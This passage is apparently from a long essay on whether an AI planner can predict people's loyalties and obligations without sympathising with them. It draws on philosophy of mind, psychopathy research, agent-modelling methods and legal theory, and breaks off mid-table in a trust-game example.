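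The machine with levers could have an internal state that includes beliefs and grievances in any amount of detail, so the argument doesn't require a behaviour-only model. Heal raised a difficulty for definitions of simulation by imagining a mind with two decision mechanisms that follow the same principles, one for its own beliefs and desires and one for imagined ones. There may have been little selection pressure for such a brain, because two mechanisms take more resources than one. Such a design is ordinary in a computer, and the two mechanisms don't have to follow the same principles. A paperclip maximiser could therefore use a humanlike decision process to predict humans without ever using it to make its own decisions.

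The argument is weakest on where this second mechanism comes from. If a human could not work out another mind from scratch, it isn't obvious that an AI could "just" model one directly. It might manage with far more computation than a brain has, or by learning from the enormous amount people have written about each other's motives. Either way, the obstacle is a lack of knowledge, which sympathy would not supply.

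In *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, David Pearce, a philosopher who wants biotechnology to abolish suffering, argues that intelligence without empathy is badly defective. He calls our usual conception of intelligence "mind-blind" because IQ tests ignore the ability to read other minds, which he credits with making humans the most cognitively successful species on Earth. He thinks an AI that could not take Dennett's intentional stance would be a crippled intelligence, and that scheming humans might always be able to outwit it. Pearce also rejects the suggestion that empathetic intelligence is only another name for being agreeable, because it is hard intellectual work to track what one person thinks another hopes a third believes, through five or six such levels.

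This is a good argument against a planner that has no model of mental states, but Yudkowsky's maximiser can have one. Pearce accepts that a partial and selective understanding of other people makes for better interrogators and torturers. Such people predict their victims well without being moved to spare them. Pearce wants a superintelligence to weigh every first-person perspective impartially, but that concerns its goal rather than its predictions.

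### Holding the same belief as Alice

Yudkowsky's separate model might still lack something that we have when we understand each other, which the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen has tried to describe. In his example, Alice usually eats Cheerios in the morning, but today she comes downstairs and doesn't get out a bowl. Then she notices green bananas on the counter, fetches a bowl, a spoon and milk, and takes a box of Cheerios from the cupboard. We can tell that she thought the Cheerios had run out, realised from the bananas that Bob had been shopping, and concluded that there would be Cheerios.

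We can explain Alice's behaviour using the proposition "There are Cheerios in the cupboard". According to Benson-Tilsen, we have another instance of the same proposition in our own minds, rather than just a representation of her belief. We can therefore work out what follows from it, what would refute it, and what somebody who believed it and wanted breakfast should do, all without observing Alice any further. When we predict where a tree will fall, by contrast, we have an estimate of its weight, but nothing in our heads is connected to that estimate in the way that the real weight is connected to wood, roots and termites, so we have to observe the tree again to find out more.

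Benson-Tilsen calls the first kind of understanding gemini modelling. A gemini model of some part of a thing is a twin of that part, in surroundings that let it work as fully and naturally as the original does. For a belief, the surroundings include the ability to draw inferences and to care whether they are true. Gemini modelling isn't quite the same as empathy. We can imitate a silly friend by making ourselves sillier, without sharing any particular belief.

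One objection is that gemini modelling is just better modelling, and that a good enough model of the tree would be a twin too. Benson-Tilsen concedes that a much better model of the tree would blur the distinction, but replies that the distinction helps to explain why such a model is so hard to get. A tree is affected by soil, weather and insects, so an accurate model of it has to include many other things. Alice's belief gets most of its meaning from a mental context that we already share with her. This reply makes a stronger case for a difference in difficulty than for a difference in kind. It explains why one person can understand another so easily, but leaves open whether an outsider could reach the same predictions with more effort.

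Whether we can use our own minds to understand one built very differently may vary from one belief to the next. Benson-Tilsen expects beliefs to mean much the same in different minds, because reasoners who pursue truth tend towards the same inferences. He treats an automated theorem prover as a borderline case. It may have a counterpart to one of our propositions as part of a logical theory, but not as part of an agent whose beliefs guide what it cares about.

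The warehouse planner is closer to us than the theorem prover is, because its beliefs guide its choices. It could share the supplier's belief that the contract fixes the price until December, along with everything this implies for her cash flow. Her belief that the warehouse owes her something for last winter is harder to share. For her, this belief makes thanks appropriate and a price demand insulting, even when no money depends on it. If the planner has nothing that works like a debt of gratitude, it has to model her belief as we model the tree, by recording the effects it has found. From these records, it might be able to predict exactly how she will react to a demand for a discount, but it might not be able to predict whether sending a letter of thanks first would improve her reaction or worsen it.

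### People who predict without caring

Yudkowsky hypothesizes that human sociopaths have empathy but not sympathy. Psychologists have tested something close to this in people with psychopathic traits, such as shallow feelings and a readiness to manipulate others. *Dissecting empathy* (2013), by Lockwood and colleagues, distinguishes affective resonance, which is feeling the same emotion you notice in someone else, from cognitive perspective-taking, which is working out what someone thinks or feels without necessarily feeling anything. They tested 55 men and 55 women with an average age of about 22. According to a summary in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (2024), people with more psychopathic traits showed less resonance but were no worse at perspective-taking, while people with more autistic traits were worse at perspective-taking but showed no less resonance.

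Results from offenders support the same conclusion. In *Theory of Mind, Social Desirability, and Unlikely Symptom Reporting in Offenders*, Nentjes, Bernstein and colleagues gave a standard theory-of-mind test to 42 psychopathic offenders, 40 other offenders and 26 non-offenders. The three groups did equally well.

But such tests tell people to think about somebody's mind. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers tested whether people also do this unprompted, in an experiment covered by Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths' Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (2018). They showed 106 male prisoners pictures of a figure standing in a room with dots on the walls. Sometimes the figure could see all the dots, and sometimes a few were behind its back. On some trials the men judged how many dots the figure could see, and on others how many they themselves could see.

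When the two numbers differ, most people slow down on both kinds of trial. The delay in reporting their own view suggests that they take in the figure's view automatically, since it is irrelevant to that question. The most psychopathic men showed the normal delay when they had to take the figure's perspective, but not when they reported their own. Men who were slowed less by the figure's view when reporting their own tended to have more assault charges. The task may not measure perspective-taking, however, since Santiesteban and colleagues found in 2014 that an arrow in place of the figure slows people down in much the same way.

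Brain recordings suggest that people can also lack the usual response when they imagine another person's pain. Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 imprisoned men while they looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. On a standard psychopathy checklist, 37 of the men scored high, 44 in the middle and 40 low. The high scorers responded typically to their own imagined pain, but not to another person's. *Psychopathic callousness and perspective taking in pain processing* (2024) describes a similar contrast in the electrical brain responses of 100 female students. The more callous students responded less when they imagined someone else being hurt, but not when they imagined being hurt themselves.

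The literature as a whole is less consistent than this. A 2021 review, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, calls the brain evidence on understanding other people's emotions mixed. In two of the studies it reviews, psychopathic participants gave normal answers but showed unusual brain activity, which might mean they reached those answers in a different way. PsyPost's *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability* describes a study in which people who scored high on "meanness" seemed better than others at working out what film characters were thinking and feeling. Most of that study's participants were young women.

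Humans, at least, can therefore predict other people to a considerable extent without caring about them. It is less clear how far this applies to a planner. Psychopathic prisoners can draw on their own experience of pain and anger, just as soldiers guess at an enemy's loyalties from their own, but a planner may lack such experience. The tests also have short, definite answers, and none of them involves predicting whether a friend will still be loyal in five years.

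The dot experiment is probably the most relevant to the weaker claim that indifferent planners *tend* to leave out people's reasons. The prisoners could take another perspective when the task required it, but apparently didn't otherwise. A planner that models minds only when it expects this to help might likewise overlook the supplier's grievance, because it would look for one only if it already suspected one existed.

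### Does care come with the machinery?

Engineers have built agents that predict others by using their own decision-making. In 2018 Roberta Raileanu and colleagues trained pairs of agents on games in which each had a hidden goal. In one game, the agents move around a grid of coins in three colours. Each agent has its own colour, which the other cannot see, and the pair does best by collecting both agents' colours and avoiding the third. An agent's policy takes as inputs its own goal and its guess about its partner's. To predict the partner, the agent runs the same policy from the partner's position with the two goals swapped. It then adjusts its guess until the policy makes the partner's observed moves likely. With these guesses, the agents learned better policies in both cooperative and competitive games.

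This approach implements simulation theory in software, and it too depends on the other agent being like the observer. Because the partner is the same sort of agent, the observer only has to infer its goal. Methods that infer goals by Bayesian reasoning from a separate model of the other agent don't need to assume that it works like the observer.

Raileanu's agents helped their partners only when the game rewarded them for it. In 2019 Bart Bussmann and colleagues used a similar method but deliberately built in consideration for others. Their agent simulates swapping places with another agent, estimates by its own standards how good that situation would be, and adds the estimate to the value it calculates for itself. In two small grid worlds, this reduced the harm it did to others while pursuing its own goal.

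In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), the AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks that some care for others could appear even if all of a brain's original rewards were selfish. A brain gets direct rewards, such as the taste of food, in only a tiny fraction of the situations it can imagine. For the rest, it has to learn to guess the reward from its internal picture of the world. Separate concepts for "I am in pain" and "someone else is in pain" would take at least twice the storage and data of a single concept of being in pain, so my pain and yours end up with similar representations. Since the learned guesses carry over between similar situations, Millidge argues, your pain will seem bad to me too.

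Millidge points to rats that will not pull a lever for food if doing so gives another rat a painful shock. The theory also predicts that we should feel more empathy for those who resemble us, which we generally do. But Millidge exempts AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a utility function it can consult for any situation. AIXI would have a very sophisticated theory of mind and no empathy. The same would be true of the warehouse planner if its U is a formula for profit. The argument applies to systems that have to learn what is valuable.

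Steven Byrnes doubts that the spillover would last. *Against empathy-by-default* (2024) compares it to a tofu-loving child's first reaction to feta. The child might feel well disposed towards feta because it looks like tofu, but after one bite will judge it by its taste. Likewise, my eating tofu has a lot in common with Ahmed's eating tofu, but only my eating it fills me up, so any competent learner will soon tell the two apart.

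A toy calculation shows why. Suppose a learner predicts reward by adding two weights, *s* for "someone is eating chocolate" and *m* for "that someone is me". At first it learns only from eating chocolate itself, which gives a reward of 1, so *s* + *m* must equal 1. If it splits the credit equally, both weights are 0.5. When it first watches Ahmed eat chocolate, it predicts a reward of 0.5, which is Millidge's spillover. No reward comes, so the error pushes *s* down. The learner's own chocolate then pushes *m* up, until *s* = 0 and *m* = 1, the only values that fit both experiences.

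When Byrnes raised the chocolate example in a comment on the essay, Millidge replied that people often do become numb to feelings they witness repeatedly. Where empathy survives, the brain may be using the early signal for something else, such as producing shared happiness for friends and schadenfreude for enemies. Millidge also agreed that strong optimisation would probably remove the effect from an AI, but hoped that developers could first use it as a starting point for training the system to care, which is a much weaker claim than that care arises on its own.

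Byrnes accepts that one kind of overlap is permanent. The brain uses some of the same neurons to think about tofu no matter who is eating it, so we can expect "empathetic simulation" by default. This simulation can serve any motive, including a torturer's. Lasting sympathy needs something more, and *Social drives 1* (2025) proposes that humans have an innate circuit that produces a real reward when a friend seems happy and a real punishment when a friend seems to suffer. Because the reward is real, the brain doesn't unlearn the sympathy. The circuit is hypothetical, but if human sympathy depends on something like it, an AI will not acquire sympathy merely by learning to predict people.

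Sympathy does not always improve prediction. Byrnes points out that if another person's suffering is unpleasant to us, we have a motive to look away or to persuade ourselves that they are fine. A manager who sympathizes with night-shift workers may therefore underestimate how exhausted they are, while a planner that feels nothing would not have this motive. Sympathy can also lead us to want for other people what we would like ourselves, instead of what they like.

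## How artificial agents model other agents

A planner can predict people even if it has no humanlike mind to simulate them with. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) surveys several decades of methods, most of them developed for games, robot football, negotiation and software assistants. Some methods tally a person's past actions, while others keep a detailed account of what the person believes, including about the planner.

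### Recording what people do

Policy reconstruction tries to infer the rule that determines which action a person takes in each situation. The oldest version, fictitious play, dates from 1951. Each player counts how often the other has made each move and treats the frequencies as probabilities. If a forklift driver has turned down three job offers from other firms, a planner using this method stores only "declined 3, accepted 0" about her.

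A single tally can't describe someone whose behaviour depends on the circumstances, so later methods keep a separate tally for each kind of situation. Choosing which situations to separate is hard, because too few distinctions make the predictions unreliable and too many leave most of the tallies empty. A method that distinguishes situations by the last five events, with ten possible forms for each event, needs 100,000 tallies. Some methods therefore look for the shortest stretch of history that predicts almost as well as a longer one. Others compare a new situation with the most similar ones on record, or train a neural network, which stores what it has learned in its connection weights. Some game-playing planners use neural networks trained to imitate human moves.

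A planner also needs initial assumptions to make predictions before it has any data. One poker program first assumes that its opponent plays a perfectly rational strategy, then gradually shifts its predictions towards the frequencies it observes. A warehouse planner that did the same would initially predict that every employee will leave for higher pay.

These are all behaviour-only models. Albrecht and Stone note that a record of someone's actions can be difficult to extend to new situations without knowing their preferences. Some methods therefore estimate preferences too. In 2004 Gal and colleagues modelled people playing simple games as weighing several social factors, such as fairness and the total benefit to everyone, and estimated the weights from recorded play.

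### Choosing from a list of types

Learning about each person from scratch takes many observations. Type-based reasoning needs fewer because it assumes that the person belongs to one of several known types. Each type is a rule that gives the probability of every action in every situation. The rule may be a tally, a network or an elaborate psychological theory. For each person, the planner stores only how probable each type is. When the person acts, the planner uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities. It multiplies each one by the chance that someone of that type would have done the same thing, then rescales them to add up to 1.

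In an invented example, a forklift driver has declined three better-paid offers, and a planner's list of types contains a money-seeking one, a habitual one that tends to stay put, and a loyal one.

| Type | Prior | Chance of declining one offer | Chance of declining all three | Probability afterwards | Probability afterwards if "loyal" is not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money-seeking | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.016 |
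| Habitual | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.338 | 0.984 |
| Loyal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.657 | – |

For the loyal type, the prior times the chance of three refusals is 0.1 × 0.729 = 0.0729. The products for the other two types are 0.0006 and 0.0375, so the loyal type's probability is 0.0729 / 0.111, or about 0.66. If the designers left loyalty off the list, the habitual type's probability would be about 0.98.

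Suppose the warehouse is moving to another city, and the driver can keep her job only if she moves too. Habit no longer favours staying with the firm, because her routine will end either way. Assume a loyal driver has an 80 percent chance of moving, and a driver of either other type has a 10 percent chance. With the full list of types, the planner estimates about a 56 percent chance that she moves. With the short list, it estimates 10 percent and starts recruiting her replacement.

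The mistake comes from the list of hypotheses, since the calculation does not use the planner's goal. A planner devoted to the driver's welfare would make the same mistake with the short list, and one that cared only about profit would get 56 percent with the full list. The goal might still affect the list indirectly, for example if the planner saved computation by dropping types that had rarely made any difference to profit.

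The planner with the short list also gets no warning that anything is wrong. Albrecht and Stone point out that these Bayesian probabilities only compare the types with one another, so nearly all the probability can settle on a type that is badly mistaken. The planner could also test the leading type by itself. A habitual driver who declines half of all offers would decline three in a row one time in eight, so three refusals are weak evidence against the type. She would decline five in a row only about 3 percent of the time, so after five refusals the planner could reject the type and fall back on a cautious default. However, the test would not reveal which type was missing. It would also be useless if the habitual type on the list declined 90 percent of offers, just as the loyal type does. Refused offers could then not distinguish habit from loyalty, although the two lead to opposite predictions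 about the move.

In 2011, Barrett and colleagues tested a type-based agent in a pursuit game on a grid. It could do well even when its list of types didn't include the other players' true types, provided that the list contained sufficiently similar ones. But types that are similar in one situation may not be similar in another. For example, a model of a habitual driver who declines 90 percent of offers can stand in very well for a model of a loyal driver before the warehouse moves, but not afterward.

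### Working back from actions to goals

Inverse planning replaces the list of types with a list of goals. It works out how a roughly rational person would pursue each goal, then reasons backwards from the person's actions to the goals that would explain them. If *g* is a goal, and the person took actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ in situations *s*₁ to *s*ₜ, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(g \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \propto P(g)\prod_{i=1}^{t} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

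The last term usually comes from the softmax rule, also called the Boltzmann rule, according to which people tend to choose better actions but don't always do so:

$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q_g(s,a')}}$$

Here *Q* is how well an action serves the goal *g*, counting both its immediate reward and the later rewards it can lead to. α measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At α = 0 the choice is random, and when α is large the person almost always picks the best action.

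The owner of the packaging firm in the earlier example can deliver at a loss of $3,000 or break the agreement at no cost. With α set to 1 and values measured in thousands of dollars, the rule gives her a 5 percent chance of delivering if she cares only about money, and an 88 percent chance if keeping her word is worth an additional $5,000 to her. A planner that initially considers these two goals equally likely will be about 95 percent sure of the second after one delivery.

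If money is the only goal on the planner's list, the planner has to treat each delivery as a mistake. Its best fit to a long run of such deliveries is α = 0, which means that she chooses at random. It would then also predict a 50% chance that she turns down a free $3,000.

The main advantage of inverse planning is that knowing a person's goal helps the planner predict what she will do in situations it has never observed. If the driver's goal is to stay with her team, the planner can weigh how much this matters to her against the trouble of moving house. This requires it to store a good deal of information about her. According to *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models* (Hu and Shu, 2023), a model of an agent needs at least a goal, beliefs about the current situation, a possibly mistaken picture of how the world works, and some way of planning.

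How the planner models mistakes can matter as much as which goals it considers. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compared the softmax rule with a model of people who plan only a few steps ahead, sometimes confuse similar goals and occasionally slip. In one experiment, volunteers watched a figure in a maze collect keys to reach one of three gems. In one sequence, the figure used a key on the first door on the way to the red gem and got stuck at the second. The volunteers realised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door. The softmax model instead assigned a higher probability to the yellow gem, because that was now the only one the figure could reach without a key.

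In a second experiment, the figure spelled words with blocks and wrote "paer" before correcting it to "pear". The softmax model favoured "reap", which was fewer moves away. Across all the sequences, the new model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the blocks, but models that allowed only for slips did slightly better on the maze sequences in which the figure just took a few wrong steps.

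The method still has the problem of the missing hypothesis. Alanqary and colleagues gave their model a fixed set of goals for each task and did not address how people come up with such possibilities.

### What people want and how they err

The maze and the blocks involved only a few possible goals and a few kinds of mistake, but ordinary life has no such limits. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that without these limits, behaviour alone cannot reveal what someone wants. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a decision procedure *p*, which turns these wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, π = *p*(*R*), which gives an action for every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some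 decision procedure produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because the procedure can ignore the reward and always output π.

At least four accounts therefore fit everything that the owner of the packaging firm does:

- She wants to keep her word and acts sensibly on this.
- She wants to break her word, but her decisions systematically defeat her own aims.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
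- In every situation, she wants exactly whatever she then does.

Choosing the simplest account does not pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. A short program can turn any account that fits into the policy by applying *p* to *R*, so no account can be much simpler than the policy. The routine and the all-purpose want each add only a line or two of code to the policy, so they are about as simple as an account can be. The self-defeating account is the sensible one with a minus sign in front of both *R* and *p*, so those two are about equally simple.

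This argument holds for any programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible account is more complicated than the empty ones because it has to specify all of a person's biases. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

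To get around the result, an agent has to assume something about people's wants or errors that it can't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a "normative assumption". The softmax rule is one, and it excludes the self-defeating account, because someone who follows the rule never prefers worse actions to better ones. But it is too strong, since people's errors are often systematic. A more flexible approach starts with the softmax rule and lets the model of people's errors adapt to the data. An agent that predicts others by running its own policy, like the ones in the coin game, makes the even stronger assumption that others decide as it does. Humans must share some normative assumptions, because they often agree about what other people want and when those people are being irrational.

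The result matters less for a planner that only needs predictions, because the observer in the proof already knows the person's entire policy and can predict every action perfectly. But the observer can't work out what would be good for the person, which matters most to a system that is supposed to help. Whatever such a system does, under some possible reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

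But a real planner has observed the owner in only a few situations and has to guess the rest of her policy. The four accounts can lead to different guesses. For example, she may well raise her price once the agreement expires if she is keeping her word, but she may carry on as before if she is following a routine. If her past behaviour doesn't show which account is right, the planner needs an assumption about people to predict what she will do, even if her welfare is not part of its goal.

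### Agents that model each other

People also respond to what they think the planner will do. Suppose the owner hears that the warehouse has asked a rival firm for a quote. To predict her reaction, the planner has to consider whether she expects to lose the contract, and possibly whether she thinks the planner expects her to walk out first.

Interactive POMDPs, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, are a standard framework for modeling other agents. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes an agent that can't see the full state of its environment. The agent stores a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and uses them to choose its actions. The interactive version adds models of the other agents to the state, so the agent also stores a probability for each possible complete model of another agent.

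Some of the planner's models of another person are "sub-intentional", meaning that they describe only her behaviour. "Intentional" models include her goals, her beliefs about the world and her beliefs about the planner. The planner predicts her action under each intentional model by solving her decision problem as she sees it. This requires predicting what she expects the planner to do, which may in turn depend on what she thinks the planner believes about her. The calculation stops at a depth fixed in advance, where it treats the other agent's behaviour as noise in the environment. The planner then uses the results from each level to solve the one above, until it can choose its own action.

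The computation required grows quickly with depth. If each agent considers five models of the other at each of three levels, there are 125 combinations at the bottom. But a few levels may be enough. In 2004 Camerer and colleagues fitted a simple recursive model to a large body of data on how people play games and found an average depth of about 1.5. People can go deeper if they have to, and Dafoe and colleagues cite evidence that they can manage at least seven levels. In tests of artificial agents, de Weerd and colleagues found no significant benefit from going deeper than two levels, although their settings included games as simple as repeated rock-paper-scissors.

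These methods usually assume that everyone chooses the best action given their beliefs, which is a more serious limitation for predicting loyalty and obligation. They can represent that the owner feels bound by a promise only if somebody has included this in her payoffs. If a motive is missing from every level of belief in the model, adding more levels won't supply it.

### Learning the hypotheses

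A system can learn hypotheses about other agents instead of relying on designers to write them. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network called ToMnet to predict the behaviour of simple agents moving around a grid. One part of the network processes recordings of an agent's earlier behaviour and condenses them into a list of numbers that describes the agent's character. A second part does the same for the current episode, producing a list that describes the agent's mental state. A third part uses both lists to predict what the agent will do next. The researchers did not specify what any of the numbers should mean.

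ToMnet learned to separate agents by their favourite objects. It also separated agents without memory into those that followed the wall on their left and those that followed the wall on their right, a difference the researchers had not noticed.

In a version of the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to find out whether children understand false beliefs, an agent sees its preferred object, then walks away to reach another target before returning. The objects sometimes swap places while it is away. An agent that can see only nearby squares will go back to the old location if the swap happens out of its sight. ToMnet saw the whole grid but correctly predicted this behavior, even when its training had included no swaps. It was less accurate about the exact limit of the agent's vision and somewhat overestimated the effect of distant changes.

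ToMnet therefore falls between a behaviour-only model and a mental-state model. It has no component designated for beliefs, but its predictions depend on what the agent has seen, which may differ from what is actually there. On Dennett's view that a representation is whatever plays the right role, ToMnet has at least a partial representation of belief. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained it to output an agent's beliefs explicitly, but this required belief reports from the agents themselves, which a warehouse planner would not have for its suppliers.

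The network's expectations also come from its training population. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on one population of agents and tested it on another, it predicted less accurately. If nobody in a planner's training data moved to another city for an employer, the planner may have the same gap as a planner with a short list of types, and the gap will be harder to find.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a method that represents a person as a short computer program. This suits routine behavior. The rule "wait for the green light, then go" is usually enough to predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing, even if the pedestrian's destination is unknown. Given a description of what someone has done, a language model writes many Python programs as hypotheses that might explain it. ROTE then weighs the programs by Bayes' rule, allowing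 for occasional departures from the routine, and runs the most probable ones to predict the next action.

Jha and colleagues asked ten people to act out ten routines in a grid world, and had 25 others predict their next moves after watching the first 20 steps. ROTE predicted the moves about as accurately as the human observers did. It also outperformed a network trained to copy behaviour and a method that combined inverse planning with a language model. In a household simulator, it again outperformed both kinds of method at predicting which tool an artificial assistant would use next. The programs it inferred in one grid also transferred to new grids better than the rival methods did.

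However, the people in the experiment had been asked to follow routines, which favours a method designed to find routines. ROTE did better than human observers on patterns such as "move up if possible, otherwise down", but worse on tasks with a purpose, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Its programs came from a small language model with 16 billion parameters, so a stronger model might well match human observers on those tasks.

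Jha and colleagues suggest that if beliefs are dispositions to act, inferring a program of this kind is equivalent to inferring beliefs. This depends on how much the program covers. "Decline every outside offer" and "Stay as long as the team stays together" both fit the forklift driver's record, but only the second predicts how the driver would respond to a move to another city, and only the second captures anything like a reason. A language model trained on a great deal of writing about people might propose the second program even if nobody had listed loyalty as a possible motive, but three refusals would not show that it was the right one.

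### A broad definition of understanding

Whether these methods give a planner any understanding of people depends partly on the definition of understanding. Dafoe and colleagues define it broadly, requiring only that an agent take others' behaviour "adequately" into account, even if its predictions are implicit. Albrecht and Stone describe poker programs that keep a set of strategies, each suited to a certain kind of opponent, and learn which to use. Such a program never predicts a move, but its choice of strategy reflects how the opponent plays, so by this definition it could count as understanding the opponent.

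There is good reason to define the word this way, because it lets researchers test whether an agent takes others' behaviour into account without first settling what goes on inside it. Rabinowitz and colleagues similarly hold that we judge human understanding of other people by how useful it is for predicting and planning, not by whether it describes their neurons accurately. A definition that required explicit beliefs and desires would also exclude a sports team whose members have learned through practice to anticipate one another without thinking.

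The drawback is that the definition puts a tally of refused job offers in the same category as a detailed model of the driver's reasons. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge a similar difference elsewhere in the paper. They observe that agents can maintain an existing form of cooperation from experience, but may need a deeper, more theoretical understanding to reach a new one, because they have no experience of it.

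The definition works better if "adequately" always refers to a stated range of situations. The tally may be adequate for predicting how the driver will answer the next offer from a firm across the road, but it is not adequate for deciding whether to advertise her job when the warehouse moves.

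## Obligation: predicting who will keep a promise or follow a rule

A record of past deliveries can show that the owner of the packaging firm keeps her agreements without showing that she regards them as binding. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought an observer who ignores whether people regard rules as binding misses something important. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he described someone who watches a busy junction and notes only what the traffic does. This observer treats a red light as a sign that cars will probably stop, as clouds are a sign of rain, while a driver treats it as a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't.

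### Accepting a rule and reporting it

Hart called the driver's attitude the internal point of view. Shapiro, in *What Is the Internal Point of View?*, argues that this means accepting a rule as a standard, although many readers take it to mean the view of anyone inside the group. People who accept a rule intend to follow it, criticise those who break it, regard such criticism as legitimate, and use words like "ought" and "wrong". A habit involves no such acceptance, so someone who often says "um" doesn't regret saying it too rarely.

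People can accept a rule without thinking it morally right. Hart allowed that they may accept rules out of tradition, long-term self-interest or a wish to do as others do, and Shapiro adds that a judge might apply the law just to collect a salary. Knowing why people accept a rule, as well as whether they do, therefore helps to predict how long they will keep following it.

The observer at the junction models only behaviour, but an outsider can also describe a group by what its members accept. A visitor can report that Episcopalians accept a rule requiring men to take off their hats in church, and predict that a man who keeps his on will get disapproving looks. The visitor doesn't have to believe that anyone ought to remove a hat. Hart studied law this way. A planner could also represent obligations as facts about people without accepting any of those obligations.

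In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested looking at the law as a "bad man" would, who cares only about what the courts will do to him. The bad man has to decide whether to obey the rules, but he accepts none of them, much like the warehouse planner. If he assumes that everybody is like him, he will expect drivers to ignore a red light at an empty junction at three in the morning, and he will be wrong about many of them. If he knows that many drivers accept the rule, he can predict that they will stop, though his only reason to stop would still be the risk of a fine.

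Hart objected that theories like Holmes's leave out people who are willing to do what the law requires if somebody will tell them what it is. This is a reason not to attribute the bad man's motives to everyone, but it doesn't show that the bad man, who only wants to avoid punishment, can't learn about other motives. On Hart's account, a legal system exists only if its officials accept the rules that determine what counts as law, so even the bad man has to predict judges who treat rules as standards.

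Hart also distinguished being obliged to do something, as when a gunman demands your money, from having an obligation to do it. The distinction leads to different predictions about what you will do once the gunman has left. *Hart's Criticisms of Austin and the Realists*, a set of Pomona College class notes, accepts the distinction but leaves open whether legal rules work mainly because people accept them. As with the supplier's penalty clause, the answer matters most for predicting behaviour once enforcement stops.

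### Whether a predictor has to take part

When someone breaks an obligation, other people usually react, and a planner has to predict that too. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the philosopher P. F. Strawson contrasted the participant stance, from which we thank or resent people, with an objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage or treat rather than reason with.

Resentment depends on more than the size of the harm. As Russell explains in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, Strawson described two kinds of consideration that reduce it. Excuses, such as accident or ignorance, show that the person meant no harm on this occasion. Exemptions, such as being a small child, show that the person is not a suitable target for resentment. Suppose the warehouse pays the owner three weeks late. Her loss is the same whether the bank's computers failed or the warehouse held the money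 to earn interest, but she will probably resent only the second. A model that includes only her losses predicts the same reaction to both. A planner that has learned what counts as an excuse can predict the difference while still taking the objective attitude towards her.

Strawson doubted that humans could keep up the objective attitude towards everyone, because we are too deeply committed to ordinary relationships. But this is a claim about human psychology, and a planner may have no such commitment.

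Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) ties obligation to demands that people can make of one another. If someone is standing on your foot, you can tell them it hurts, which gives them the same reason to move that any bystander would have to help. Or you can demand that they get off, which presupposes that you have the authority to make the demand and that they are answerable to you. For Darwall, being under a moral obligation means being answerable in this way.

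A planner can predict whether people will meet their obligations without taking the participant stance, but it needs that stance to be bound by an obligation or to hold someone else to one. On R. Jay Wallace's account, which Russell discusses, holding people responsible means holding them to moral expectations that you accept yourself. A planner that accepts no such expectations can't hold people responsible, but it can still predict the behavior of people who do.

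Taking part does make prediction easier in practice. People who grow up with a set of obligations learn which excuses count, whereas an outsider must work this out from cases, and the answers vary. Russell objects that Wallace's account fits modern Western ideas of obligation and treats shame cultures, which have different patterns of emotional response, as merely analogous. A planner that learned about obligation in one country could misjudge suppliers in another. People may also feel less bound to a buyer if they know it doesn't consider itself bound to them, so the planner may need to predict how they will react to its own indifference.

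### The trust game

Economists have tried to measure how much obligations affect behaviour when nobody enforces them. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, used a trust game for two anonymous players. Player A can stay out, in which case each player gets $5, or go in and leave the decision to player B. B can then either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10, and A gets $12 unless the die shows a one, and nothing if it does. A's expected payoff from a roll is $10. When A gets nothing, A can't tell whether B took the $14 or rolled a one.

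A planner given only the payoffs predicts that B will take the $14 and that A will foresee this and stay out. It also predicts that a promise from B will change nothing, because B loses no money by breaking it.

There are two main explanations of why a promise might matter after all. Charness and Dufwenberg proposed that people feel guilty when they let others down. Let τ be B's estimate of how probable A thinks it is that B will roll. B then thinks that A expects to receive 10τ dollars. If γ measures how sensitive B is to guilt,

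$$U_B(\text{roll}) = 10, \qquad U_B(\text{take}) = 14 - \gamma \times 10\tau$$

B rolls if 10γτ is more than 4. A promise works indirectly in this model, by raising A's expectations and therefore τ.

The alternative is that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects. If *m* is 1 when B has made a promise to this particular A and 0 otherwise, and *c* is the cost of breaking it,

$$U_B(\text{roll}) = 10, \qquad U_B(\text{take}) = 14 - c\,m$$

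Now B keeps a promise to roll if *c* is more than 4. The table shows what B would do in three situations if γ is 0.6 and *c* is 5. B rolls whenever taking the money is worth less than 10.

| Situation | Value of taking the money: guilt | Value of taking the money: broken word |
|---|---|---|
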